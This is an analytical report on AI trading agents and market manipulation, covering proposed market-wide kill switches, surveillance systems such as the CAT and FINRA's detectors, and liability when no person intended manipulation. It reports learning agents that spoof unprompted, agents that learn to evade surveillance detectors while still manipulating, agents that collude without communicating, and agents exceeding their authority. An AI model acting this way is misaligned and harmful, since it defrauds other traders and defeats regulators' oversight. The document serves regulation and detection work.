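On 30 June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of stopping faulty AI models across an entire market. In her speech *Agents of change*, given at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Portugal, she said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). Seers (2026), reporting on the speech, cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms already used AI agents. That figure covers all kinds of work, so it gives little idea of how many agents are used for trading.

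Breeden worries that many agents might react to the same event in the same way and make a fall in prices worse, especially if their aims had drifted from what their owners intended. Checks at individual firms would be a poor defence. If 1,000 agents at 50 firms all sold at once, each agent could stay within its limits, and no firm would see a reason to use its kill switch. Breeden also thinks it is unrealistic for a person to approve everything agents do.

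She therefore asked, as a research question and not a firm proposal, whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims, and whether markets with many agents are resilient enough. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, to learn which features of agents make them herd. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank had announced work on herding in April, when it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI.

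A switch that stops only orders from a faulty model would require information that exchanges don't routinely have. RTS 6 requires a firm to know which of its algorithms sent an order, but two firms' algorithms can depend on the same language model without either firm knowing that the other uses it. Somebody would also have to decide within minutes that the model was at fault. When Citigroup caused a crash, the bank's own monitoring team spent minutes looking for the cause.

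A more basic objection is that halts can reduce liquidity. Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being trapped, which brings the halt closer. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide halt that paused trading after a fall of 5% and closed the market after a fall of 7%. The market hit both thresholds on the first day. Three days later it closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the system that evening. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first pause had an obvious reason to sell before the second. The American thresholds are further apart, which should weaken this effect.

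Trading halts in individual securities can also disrupt trading in others. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Market makers normally price a fund from the shares it holds, which was difficult while trading in some of those shares was halted. Many quoted wider spreads or withdrew.

Switching off AI models could do more damage than an ordinary trading halt if some of them were acting as market makers. Cancelling their orders while everyone else kept trading would remove depth when it was most needed. At the worst point of the October 2025 crypto crash, disabling a token's largest supplier of orders would typically have halved the remaining depth.

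Trading in the E-mini paused for five seconds in May 2010, and prices steadied soon afterwards even though no trader had been removed from the market. One episode can't prove that the pause steadied them, but it is a precedent for briefly stopping all traders, which doesn't require anyone to work out which model is faulty.

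## How regulators detect manipulation

A spoofer's false order looks ordinary until someone compares it with the trader's sale on the other side of the order book and the cancellation that follows. Order checks rarely make that comparison, so it is left to surveillance, which means examining orders and trades afterwards to find suspected abuse.

### Following one order

Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 900 shares, and the broker sends 300 to one exchange and 600 to another. The broker and both exchanges each record the order under their own numbers, so a regulator has to work out which records belong together. That is a big job in the United States, where FINRA (2026) counts 29 exchanges, roughly 40 alternative trading systems and hundreds of dealers that fill customers' orders themselves.

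For decades American regulators sent brokers questionnaires, called blue sheets, to find out who had traded a share. Brokers now answer electronically, but blue sheets still cover only completed trades. They can show who bought shares just before a takeover, but are little help against spoofing because the false orders usually don't trade. After the flash crash of May 2010, the SEC found that it lacked the data to reconstruct the order books of individual shares accurately.

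In 2012 the SEC therefore told FINRA and the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database of orders for American shares and options on them. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), they didn't finish it until July 2024. Brokers and exchanges report when they receive an order, where they send it, and every change, trade and cancellation. The operator, a subsidiary of FINRA, links these reports into one history for each order, so regulators can trace the 300 shares and the 600 shares to the same customer's request.

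Each customer has a code that stays the same across brokers, so investigators can find someone who places false orders through one broker and sells through another. The code identifies the customer, not the program that chose the order, so investigators who trace an AI agent's order find the agent's owner.

Traders also have to register with the SEC and give their brokers an identification number if they trade at least 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or ten times as much in a month. The $250 million purchase that would move a heavily traded share by 1% is well above this threshold.

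### Cuts and lawsuits

The CAT recorded 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 600 billion per trading day. That is more than ten times what its designers planned for in 2016, when the SEC expected it to cost $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was $249 million, and the SEC (2026) attributes the overrun largely to growth in trading. Cloud computing cost $135 million in 2024, less than a dollar per million events, so the expense comes mainly from the number of events.

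The SEC has cut the budget of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to about $156 million for 2026. In September 2025 it dropped a requirement to link each day's orders by noon on the following day. In January 2026 it approved removing customers' names, addresses and dates of birth, partly because of privacy concerns. Investigators can still follow a customer's code, but they have to ask a broker whose code it is. Further cuts in March, expected to save $55 million to $73 million a year, included deleting data older than three years (Markets Media, *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years*, 2026).

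Deleting old data is likely to hurt slow investigations most. The Sarao and JPMorgan cases both reached back more than three years. They concerned futures, which the CAT doesn't cover, but a case about shares can reach back just as far. FTF News quotes Schiffrin, a critic of the SEC, who predicts "death by a thousand cuts" for the CAT.

The CAT also faces lawsuits. In 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's method of dividing the database's costs, in a case that the trading firm Citadel Securities helped bring. Opponents challenged the funding again in March 2026. A class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the database at all.

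On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and pay for it with money from Congress (Newsfile, *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). Brokers and exchanges would still report substantially the same information. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* notes that the SEC recovers its funding through fees on exchanges and FINRA, which will probably pass them on. The public will have 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. Accounting Today reported in August that such changes were unlikely before late 2027. The proposal makes it less plausible that the SEC wants to abolish the database quietly, though it would leave the earlier cuts in place.

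### Europe and Britain

In the EU and Britain, which have no single database like the CAT, investment firms send their national regulator a report of each completed trade by the end of the next working day. The FCA receives tens of millions of these reports on a typical day. Each report identifies the buyer and the seller, for instance by a passport number, so European regulators have a customer's identity from the start, whereas American ones now have to ask for it. Exchanges keep records of unfilled orders for five years and hand them over on request.

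These reports also contain a code for the person or algorithm at the firm that made the investment decision. The code helps when a bank's own program is at fault, but less so when a customer has connected an outside AI agent to an account, because the firm would normally report the decision as the customer's.

In the EU, manipulation can cross national borders more easily than order records do. A 2024 law requires the regulators of exchanges with a lot of cross-border business to set up a system for sharing order data.

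### From an alert to a case

Brokers and exchanges do much of the first review. Suppose a broker's surveillance software raises an alert because an account placed a large buy order, sold 900 shares and then cancelled the buy order. This could be spoofing, but an honest investor might have done the same if bad news about the company came out just after the buy order. An analyst replays the order book, checks the news and looks at the account's history. News might explain one such episode, but it is unlikely to explain 40 in a month.

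If no innocent explanation fits, a European or British firm must send the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report without delay. The report describes the orders, identifies the customer and explains why the firm is suspicious. It can cover orders that never traded, and the firm must not warn the customer. In recent years the FCA has received a few thousand of these reports a year, most of them about insider dealing rather than manipulation. The EU has applied a similar duty to crypto firms since the end of 2024.

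American brokers file suspicious activity reports with the Treasury's financial crime unit, generally within 30 days, and the SEC and FINRA can consult them. Brokers' initial reviews vary in quality. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) lists weaknesses that FINRA has found at brokers, including poorly tuned alerts, weak documentation and too little comparison between products or between customers. A broker that checks each account separately will miss two customers who are working together.

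The regulator can combine a firm's report with records from other firms, ask for the customer's explanation and pass the case to its enforcement staff. FINRA also runs its own surveillance across exchanges. Its chief executive, Robert Cook, explains in *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI* that it can discipline brokers and their employees but refers other suspects to the SEC or another agency. Even when a trading pattern strongly suggests manipulation, the trader's intention may still have to be proved in court.

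### Rules and learned detectors

A rule-based detector raises an alert when orders meet conditions that a person wrote. A rule against wash trading, for example, flags trades in which the same customer is both buyer and seller. Analysts can easily explain such an alert, and a tester can read the code to see whether it checks the right conditions. But someone has to think of the pattern in advance, and a threshold that suits a calm market may produce too many alerts in a volatile one.

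Some detectors learn their criteria from data. One approach trains a program on examples of trading that people have labelled as manipulative or honest. This requires many examples of manipulation, and confirmed ones are scarce. Another approach, anomaly detection, trains a program on ordinary trading and flags whatever departs from it. This requires few labels or none, but unusual trading is often honest. For example, a surprise interest-rate decision can disrupt normal trading patterns more than manipulation does.

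### How well detectors perform

Confirmed cases are scarce, so many studies create artificial ones. Byrd describes work by Cao and colleagues, who inserted artificial spoofing into the records of four shares and trained programs to find it. This shows that a program can recognise the spoofing its designers had in mind, but the traders in the records can't react to the false orders. Mendonça and colleagues used expert-written rules to find likely spoofing in a Brazilian broker's records, which followed individual traders under anonymous identifiers. Without confirmed cases to compare against, they couldn't establish that it was spoofing.

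*Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, 2026) uses minute-by-minute prices of the Bank Nifty index and its options from the days on which SEBI alleges that Jane Street manipulated the index. One measure is how quickly an option's sensitivity to the index changes. That speed should jump when somebody forces the index up and again when the index falls back.

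The researchers trained the detectors on data from 2022, a year with no days on SEBI's list, and set the alert thresholds using the eight days on the list from 2023. They then tested the detectors, without changing the thresholds, on 209 trading days in 2024, ten of which were on the list.

| Detector | Listed days caught | Days flagged | Flagged days that were on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 10 of 10 | 41 | 24% |
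| Isolation forest | 8 of 10 | 31 | 26% |
| Separate autoencoders for calm and volatile markets | 7 of 10 | 26 | 27% |

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses data and tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar data well, so a large error indicates something unusual. An isolation forest splits the data at random many times and flags the points that are easiest to separate from the rest.

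Flagging 41 of the 209 days at random would have caught about two of the ten listed days, so the autoencoder clearly did better than chance. The separate autoencoders produced fewer alerts but missed three listed days. The weaker detectors also had trouble with two days when the alleged manipulation took place near the close, without a sharp rise and reversal.

The test was easier than finding an unknown scheme because Chen and Hybinette chose their measures to match the pattern in SEBI's order. They also illustrate that pattern with a day from the test year, 17 January 2024. Catching all ten days shows only that the results match SEBI's allegations, which are still in dispute and may be wrong.

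The false alarms are just as uncertain, because SEBI investigated one firm and some of the other 31 flagged days may have involved manipulation by someone else. Chen and Hybinette note that the same measures drove the alerts on listed and unlisted days in almost the same proportions, which they take as a sign that SEBI's list may be incomplete. This is weak evidence, because a detector with only three inputs would probably react in much the same way to honest trading that looked similar.

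A further test used American shares and the SEC's 2026 complaint against a trader named Patel. The SEC alleges that he pushed up thinly traded shares with rapid orders and sold them within minutes, more than a thousand times. The shape of the price changes was a useful signal in both India and America, but their speed was useful only in India. A score for a sharp rise followed by a reversal ranked a day listed in the complaint above an unlisted day 91% of the time for one share and 81% for another.

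Computing speed is a smaller obstacle. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) describes a rule for crypto exchanges that checks each order in less than 100 microseconds. The rule comes from a model of when a large order would move the price enough to make spoofing profitable. It finds orders worth a closer look but doesn't prove manipulation, since an honest trader can have a good reason to place the same order.

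### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a regulator examines 1,000,000 account-days (one account's trading on one day), and 100 of them are manipulative. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones produces 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is correct. If an analyst needs 15 minutes for each alert, reviewing all 10,089 takes about 2,500 hours.

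Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last ten cases:

| Honest account-days wrongly flagged | Total alerts | Real cases among them | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 190 | 90 | 47% |

The test on Indian options was easier, because about one day in 21 was on SEBI's list, compared with one account-day in 10,000 in the example. If none of the unlisted days involved manipulation, the autoencoder wrongly flagged 31 of 199, or nearly 16%. At that rate, a detector that caught every manipulative account-day in the example would raise about 156,000 alerts to find 100 cases. The comparison is rough, because one figure counts market days and the other counts account-days, but it shows why a detector can do well in a study and be unusable on a whole market.

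Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly, is especially misleading here. A program that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate in the example. In a simulated market, Koduru, a researcher at the Stevens Institute of Technology, similarly found that a detector trained by reinforcement learning was about 99% accurate but almost never identified spoofing. GPT-4 raised no alerts. It received a text description of market conditions at a single moment, which gave it little evidence of spoofing because spoofing is a sequence of orders.

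A second detector can remove many false alarms. If it also catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, it reduces the 10,089 alerts to about 181, of which 81 are real. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. In practice, they will often flag the same honest traders, so more false alarms remain.

Repeated alerts about the same account are useful evidence too, but some legitimate firms trigger them regularly. Nandi and colleagues tested a machine-learning detector that wrongly flagged 15 of 100 sessions of a large market maker.

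### What FINRA discloses

FINRA is unusually open about its use of machine learning. In its podcast transcript *Deep Learning* (2022), Susan Tibbs, who ran its manipulation surveillance, and C.K. Chow, who led its data scientists, describe replacing 11 sets of rules with eight deep-learning models. FINRA was then processing more than 200 billion market events a day. Tibbs's group looked for practices including spoofing, layering, wash trading and marking the close.

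Chow compares the method to image recognition. His team turned market data into charts in which an experienced analyst could see that something was wrong, then trained the models to recognise the same thing. The charts also help the staff who review the results. When the team had too few real examples of a type of manipulation, they looked for more or created some. Chow says the first version of every model was imperfect, and that testing was harder than before because there were no written rules to check the code against.

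FINRA staff review everything the models flag. They discuss the models' mistakes with the data scientists, who add or remove training examples. Tibbs doubted that FINRA would ever automate this retraining. Manual retraining is slower, but it prevents a model from learning from its own errors without anyone noticing. Exchanges and other regulators also send examples of suspicious activity, which FINRA can add to the training data without writing a new rule for each.

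The machine-learning programme has grown since then. Cook says FINRA runs many AI algorithms on hundreds of billions of events a day and monitors trading across markets for 26 exchanges and similar bodies under contract. Staff also use language models for supporting work, such as summarising the investor complaints FINRA receives, which have numbered more than 10,000 a year. FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, says in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* that firms need people who are accountable for what their AI does, and that this will matter more as agents become more autonomous.

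None of these accounts includes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. FINRA has a good reason to keep the details of its detectors secret, since manipulators could use them. Overall error rates would reveal much less, and without them outsiders can't tell whether the eight models work better than the 11 sets of rules they replaced.

### What surveillance misses

Confirmed cases are scarce, partly because investigations take years, and they include only manipulators whom investigators noticed and could prosecute. A detector trained on these cases may become very good at finding spoofers like Smith and Nowak but remain poor at finding a strategy that a learning program discovered on its own.

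Regulators also have trouble detecting manipulation that spans several markets. The CAT helps when a trader moves a share's price to profit from options on it, because it covers both. It would not have contained Sarao's orders for E-mini futures, even though the crash in which he traded was one of the reasons for building it. The CFTC oversees those futures, and Sarao was in London, so that case needed cooperation between agencies and countries. The CAT also does not cover swaps, so Archegos' bets would have appeared in it only as share purchases by banks.

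Manipulation is even harder to detect in crypto markets. Blockchains publish every transaction but identify wallets, not people. Large exchanges that run their own order books usually keep customers' orders off the blockchain, so outsiders can't connect a cancelled order with the same customer's later trade. *Learning the Spoofability* describes research on detecting fast manipulation at such exchanges as sparse. No US database combines these exchanges' orders the way the CAT combines orders for shares. Someone who manipulates a coin's price on one exchange to profit on another may leave each exchange with only part of the evidence.

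Surveillance is also slow compared with trading. Brokers report to the CAT after the event, and analysts may open an alert days later. By then an agent could have closed its positions and its owner could have withdrawn the money. Surveillance can still deter owners, who have to expect that investigators will eventually trace the trades to them through the customer code.

### Traders who adapt

People change their behaviour when they learn what triggers an investigation, so a detector that works today may become less useful. In *Market Manipulation*, Wang and Wellman (2020) modelled this as a contest between a regulator who keeps improving a detector and a manipulator who keeps adapting to it. According to CHAI's *IJCAI-20 Accepts Michael Wellman Paper* (2020), they concluded that software can generate many new manipulation strategies automatically and that regulators could use these to train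 more robust detectors.

This would also ease the shortage of examples. But generated strategies prepare a detector only for what the generator can produce, and real traders may use other strategies. Regulators would still need to test the detector on confirmed cases of manipulation.

A learning program might learn to evade detection without anyone intending it to. If its owner reduces its reward whenever the firm's own surveillance raises an alert, the program learns to avoid alerts, but it may still manipulate the market. Byrd's steered agents had low detector scores, yet the traders around them lost heavily. To check whether its program has really improved, a firm should therefore keep at least one detector out of the training and use it only for testing.

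### Proposals for AI-based supervision

In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) argue that reviewing models before use and periodically afterwards, as financial firms usually do, doesn't suit systems that keep learning. They propose four layers of automated supervision. A module beside each trading model would block forbidden behaviour within milliseconds. Software at each firm would collect results from all the firm's models and enforce its policies. Agents run by regulators would search anonymised data from many firms for collusion or other dangerous patterns, and independent auditors would run their own checks.

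The regulators' layer could help detect the herding that Breeden worries about, and anonymised data might be enough for that. But to catch one trader who uses several firms, the regulator would need an identifier that is the same at each firm, like the CAT's customer code. Many firms would also have to agree on what to report, which could be slow, since the CAT took 12 years from order to completion.

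Kurshan and colleagues want the modules to differ in design and the layers to be independent, so that an attacker who takes over one does not control the rest. They warn that financial firms already depend on a few outside AI suppliers. If the trading agent and the software supervising it used the same language model, both might miss the same problem.

The proposal includes a case study of agents that learn to spoof, in which the layers contain the spoofing as it happens. The case study illustrates the design, but it can't show how often the system would interrupt honest trading at real firms. False alarms would be more serious here than in ordinary surveillance, where a wrong alert wastes some of an analyst's time. A module that acts within milliseconds would stop an honest market maker before anyone had looked at the evidence. FINRA's models, which have a longer record than any of these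 proposals, only flag cases for people to review.

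## Who is liable when no person intended the manipulation

The owner of an AI agent that manipulates a market may have asked it only to make a profit. Whether the owner has broken the law then depends on how the law defines manipulation. The American definition depends mostly on intent, while the EU definition gives more weight to how the orders affected the market.

### Intent in American law

The main prohibition for shares is Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers manipulative and deceptive conduct. The Supreme Court has limited it to people who intend to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Most appeals courts also accept recklessness, which means ignoring a risk of misleading others that was too obvious to miss.

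The traditional offence of manipulating a futures price is harder to prove. The CFTC must show that the defendant could influence the price, that the price became artificial, and that the defendant caused the artificial price and intended to. In 2018 a New York judge ruled against the CFTC in a case about the trading firm DRW, whose bids had raised the settlement price of an interest-rate contract. DRW thought the contract was worth more than others were paying. The CFTC had proved neither an artificial price nor an intent to create one.

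A 2010 law prohibits spoofing in futures markets and defines it as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. The order doesn't have to move the price or make money. But under the CFTC's 2013 guidance, recklessness is not enough, so liability depends on what the trader intended when placing the order.

### The Coscia case

Michael Coscia was the first person convicted under the spoofing law. The Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals upheld his conviction in *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), which shows how a jury can infer intent from the design of a program.

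Coscia traded futures for about ten weeks in 2011 with two programs he had commissioned. In one episode, the programs offered five copper contracts for sale and placed much larger buy orders. Once the five contracts had sold, the programs reversed the pattern, offering 184 contracts for sale and buying five back one price step lower. This took about two thirds of a second. One price step on five copper contracts is only $62.50, but Coscia repeated the process tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

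Coscia argued that his large orders were real because anyone could have traded with them, and that fast traders cancel 98% of their orders. The court replied that a spoofer already intends to cancel when placing an order, while an honest trader cancels because of something that happens afterward. Coscia's programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as the small order had traded completely. They also cancelled if any part of a large order traded, which suggests that he did not want those orders to trade.

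The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy and "pump" the market. The trading records were consistent with his testimony. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders traded, but only 0.08% of his large ones did. According to one study, 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the book for more than a second, compared with 65% of other fast traders' large orders. When investigators asked why only the large orders had these cancellation rules, Coscia said the program was just written that way.

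The judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

### The same evidence against a learning program

Byrd's learning agent came to spoof in a simulated market although nobody had told it to. If a firm ran such an agent on a real exchange, prosecutors would have only part of the evidence they had against Coscia:

| Evidence against Coscia | Equivalent for a learned strategy |
|---|---|
| He asked the programmer for a decoy | The owner asked for profit |
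| The code cancelled large orders before they could trade | No such rule in the code, though tests may show that the program behaves this way |
| Large orders almost never traded | The same, if the program has learned to avoid it |
| Large orders lasted a fraction of a second | Possibly the same |
| He could not explain the cancellation rules | The owner can truthfully say that nobody wrote any |

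The trading records would still show what the program did, but no longer what a person wanted. The program's own "intent" is also hard to establish. When a Q-learning agent places a large order, its table contains no decision to cancel it, only a high value for placing it, learned from profitable cancellations in training. A language-model agent, however, might write down a plan to cancel. A company is normally responsible for its employees' intentions, but software is neither an employee nor a legal person. No American court appears to have decided whether a program's plan can count as its owner's.

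Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) argues that manipulation law has always assumed that someone intends to mislead the market, and that AI agents directly threaten this assumption. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) describes the same difficulty in applying Section 10(b) and the wire fraud law when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern by itself.

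A law based on intent can also favour firms that don't check what their programs do. In the model by Cartea and colleagues, a market maker's program starts to spoof if the firm makes it less averse to holding positions. A firm that changes this setting and never looks at the orders that result has a better defence than one that investigates but is slow to act.

Ignorance doesn't protect a firm indefinitely. Suppose a program spoofs for three weeks before the firm's surveillance raises 40 alerts, and a manager reads them but leaves the program running. From then on, prosecutors can argue that the manager knew what the orders were for. Deliberately avoiding the alerts wouldn't help much, because American courts treat people who suspect the truth and take steps not to confirm it as if they knew. The gap in the law is therefore widest before anyone notices the pattern, and that period can be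 long enough to make a profit, as Coscia did in ten weeks.

Liability for recklessness may narrow the gap further for shares. Several published experiments have produced spoofing or other manipulation by rewarding a program for profit, so a firm that runs such a program without testing it for manipulation is ignoring a known risk. It is uncertain whether the risk is obvious enough for ignoring it to count as reckless, because all of those experiments took place in simulations.

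The SEC can also use Section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act of 1933, which requires only negligence and covers conduct that operates as a fraud on buyers of securities. It could apply to an agent that inflates a share's price with false buy orders and then sells. It would not cover an agent that frightens other investors into selling to it cheaply. A criminal conviction would still require proof of a guilty state of mind.

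### Effects in European law

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders and trades that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that hold a price at an artificial level. A regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone intended this. The regulation explicitly mentions algorithmic trading, and its list of warning signs includes orders that change the best available price and are cancelled before they trade. The orders placed by Byrd's agent would fit that description, whatever its owner had asked it to do.

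Britain has a version of the same regulation, and its courts had rejected an intent requirement earlier. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ruled against the broker Winterflood, which had argued that conduct was market abuse under the law at the time only if its purpose was to mislead the market.

National regulators in the EU must be able to fine a firm at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover for manipulation. However, the EU directive on criminal penalties only requires member states to criminalise manipulation that is serious and intentional. An owner whose agent learned to spoof could therefore face a heavy fine but would probably not go to prison.

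Intentions still matter when the test looks at effects. A large buy order gives a false signal if the trader doesn't want to buy, but an honest investor may cancel a large order too. A trader can also defend itself by showing legitimate reasons for an order that follows an accepted market practice, but regulators have accepted very few such practices. In most disputes a regulator will have to rely on a repeated pattern of orders, as in Coscia's trading records. Such evidence suits cases involving learning programs quite well, because it remains available when nobody planned the strategy.

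### Azzutti's four scenarios

*Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (Azzutti, 2024) distinguishes four situations by how far people are involved. The AI may be the victim of a manipulator, cause unintended disruption, serve someone who knowingly misuses it, or manipulate the market autonomously.

Existing law can deal with most of these cases. Coscia knowingly misused his programs, and the trading algorithms that reacted to his false orders were his victims, so one prosecution covered both the misuse and the deception. Knight Capital's router caused unintended disruption, and the SEC penalised Knight for poor controls without having to allege manipulation. Only autonomous manipulation leaves no obvious person to accuse. The categories can overlap, though, because a firm that notices its program has learned to manipulate and lets it continue is then knowingly misusing it.

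Azzutti still finds the EU rules inadequate for such programs and recommends a clearer definition of manipulation centred on harm, and several layers of criminal and administrative liability. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* also proposes replacing tests of intent with tests of harm, which would make it easier to establish liability for plain damage when the motive is unclear.

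But harm is hard to measure. At Coscia's sentencing, the judge used his gain in place of his victims' losses, because nobody could reasonably work out who had lost how much in thousands of anonymous trades. One firm testified that it had lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and another that it had "probably" lost a few hundred thousand dollars. A gain can be a poor guide to the loss. In Byrd's simulation, the misled traders lost more than 100 times what the spoofing agent earned. A penalty based on harm would be far larger there than one based on profit, but a regulator could calculate it only by estimating what prices would have been without the false orders.

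Strict liability for harm would also affect honest firms. If a market maker had to pay whenever its program's orders misled somebody, it might quote less, which would reduce the market depth that makes manipulation difficult.

### Collusion without an agreement

American competition law prohibits agreements to restrain trade, but similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself prove that they agreed. Goldstein explains that regulators have been comfortable looking for communication or intent because they assume people find it hard to keep up collusion without talking to each other. The agents in the experiments by Dou and colleagues kept up collusion without communicating. Goldstein therefore argues that regulators may have to change their approach where algorithms trade, and that the case for change is even stronger for coordinated manipulation because it also makes prices less stable.

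Goldstein's point about evidence is convincing, but he doesn't propose a rule, and one would be hard to write. The agents that colluded held back from trading on their information. No law obliges a trader to use all of its information, and a cautious fund also holds back, for good reasons. Where the agents held back because of a learning mistake, fining them for collusion would amount to punishing a bad estimate.

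Requiring firms to test programs together would be more practical than banning programs from learning not to compete. A firm can't easily know what its competitors' programs will learn, but it can run several copies of its own in a simulated market and see whether they stop competing.

### Duties to supervise

Regulators often say that firms already have duties that don't depend on anyone's intent. According to FINRA's 2026 oversight report, quoted in *AI In The Crosshairs* (Young, 2026), FINRA's rules and the securities laws apply to generative AI just as they do to "any other technology or tool". FINRA's chief information officer told a conference in October that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew.

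FINRA's rule on self-trades is an example of such a duty. When a firm's orders accidentally trade with each other, FINRA generally treats the trades as genuine, but the firm must have procedures to detect and prevent a pattern of self-trades from one algorithm or related ones. If a broker used Claude Sonnet as a market maker and it traded with itself as often as it did in *TradeGauntlet*, FINRA could examine those procedures without having to determine what the model was trying to do.

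Supervising an AI agent may be harder than supervising a person. According to Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion FINRA published in January said that agents may act beyond the authority their users gave them, and that their decisions can involve too many steps for a firm to reconstruct afterwards. FINRA still left the responsibility with the firm.

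Hall (2024) made a stronger version of this argument in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. He argued that a manager who chooses a highly complex trading program over a simpler one is responsible if it misbehaves in a way that a simplified explanation of it didn't predict. On this view, a firm couldn't excuse itself by saying that nobody understood the program.

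Hall imagined a program that learns to profit from instability and so makes a market shock worse. He suggested training such programs on the regulatory rule book and repeating the training so they don't forget it. Firms would also have to test whether a program has learned to comply or only to avoid getting caught. Byrd's steered agents had low detector scores, which shows how difficult that test could be.

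Supervisory duties cover much, but not all, of the gap left by an intent requirement. An American broker has a defence if it had reasonable procedures and followed them. If an agent manipulates the market anyway, the broker may have done nothing wrong, and perhaps nobody else intended the manipulation. A penalty for poor supervision also provides less evidence about the trades themselves, so it gives other traders less help in recovering their losses.

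### Customer, broker and developer

Hall had in mind a trading firm whose manager chooses the program, watches it and keeps the profits. With a retail agent, these roles can belong to three parties. Suppose a customer connects an AI company's model to an account at an online broker and tells it to make as much money as possible trading shares of small companies. The agent finds that false buy orders are profitable and starts placing them.

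The customer owns the account and receives the profit, but may have no idea what the agent is doing. Robinhood notifies customers of every trade, but those notices may not reveal the manipulation, because the false orders are rarely filled. Under American law the customer would probably lack the necessary intent, at least until someone pointed out the pattern. In the EU the customer could break the rules without knowing it. This seems harsh for an amateur, who has no compliance department and is far less able than a bank to test the agent.

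The broker sees every order, including cancelled ones, and has a duty to watch for manipulation. But much of the regulators' language applies poorly to the broker's role. FINRA's 2026 report discusses firms that use AI in their business, and the broker can argue that the customer, not the broker, is using it. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*, Robinhood calls outside agents third-party tools and states in its disclosures that customers assume all the risk of the agents' trades.

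Such a disclaimer can determine who bears a trading loss, but it can't remove the broker's legal duties, because the Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with it. It is unsettled which duties apply. For example, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest covers a broker's recommendations to retail customers, and a broker will argue that it made no recommendation when an outside agent picks the shares.

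Who is liable may depend on the product. Finder reports that SoFi's Composer follows rules that the customer sets and can test on past data, so the customer has at least chosen the strategy. Robinhood's newer in-app agent is harder to describe as somebody else's tool, because Robinhood built it.

The developer of the model knows the most about how it behaves in general, but usually knows nothing about a particular customer's trades. American law can punish people who help others manipulate markets, but only if there was a violation and the helper acted knowingly or, in SEC cases, at least recklessly. Even a programmer who writes custom trading software may escape liability. Prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built a program for Navinder Sarao. In 2019 a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, and the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, which prosecutors then dropped.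 The developer of a general-purpose model is much further removed from the trades than Thakkar was.

The customer has the agent's instructions, the broker has its orders, and the developer may have a record of the model's reasoning. An investigator would need all three to find out whether the agent began spoofing on its own or followed a hint from the customer. The broker is the easiest of the three to hold responsible for stopping the pattern, because it is already regulated and can see the orders without knowing anyone's motive.

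### The letter to the SEC

On 23 June 2026 Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, and several colleagues sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about trading agents. They asked whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations, what liability developers bear, and when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or investment adviser. They also asked whether the SEC requires limits on orders and positions, and whether it needs new powers from Congress.

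The letter is mainly about protecting investors. Manipulation comes up in questions about whether AI models can comply with securities law and whether similar agents could together endanger the market. Foster and Sherman also urged the SEC to return to the issues in its 2023 proposal on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software, which it withdrew in 2025.

They asked for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a personal blog post, found no public reply by 13 August and no rule on trading agents in the regulatory agenda that Atkins had described in July. No reply or rule appears to have followed. The SEC does not have to answer, because the letter is a request from members of the minority party, not a subpoena.

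The closest thing to an answer predates the letter and comes from *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, a speech published in May. Atkins said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy and that the SEC won't dictate which models they use. This is clear enough for a bank that runs its own trading program. But as elmerdata.ai points out, it doesn't settle who has "deployed" an agent when the broker provides the account, another company provides the model and the customer connects the two.

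## Which controls would have to fail

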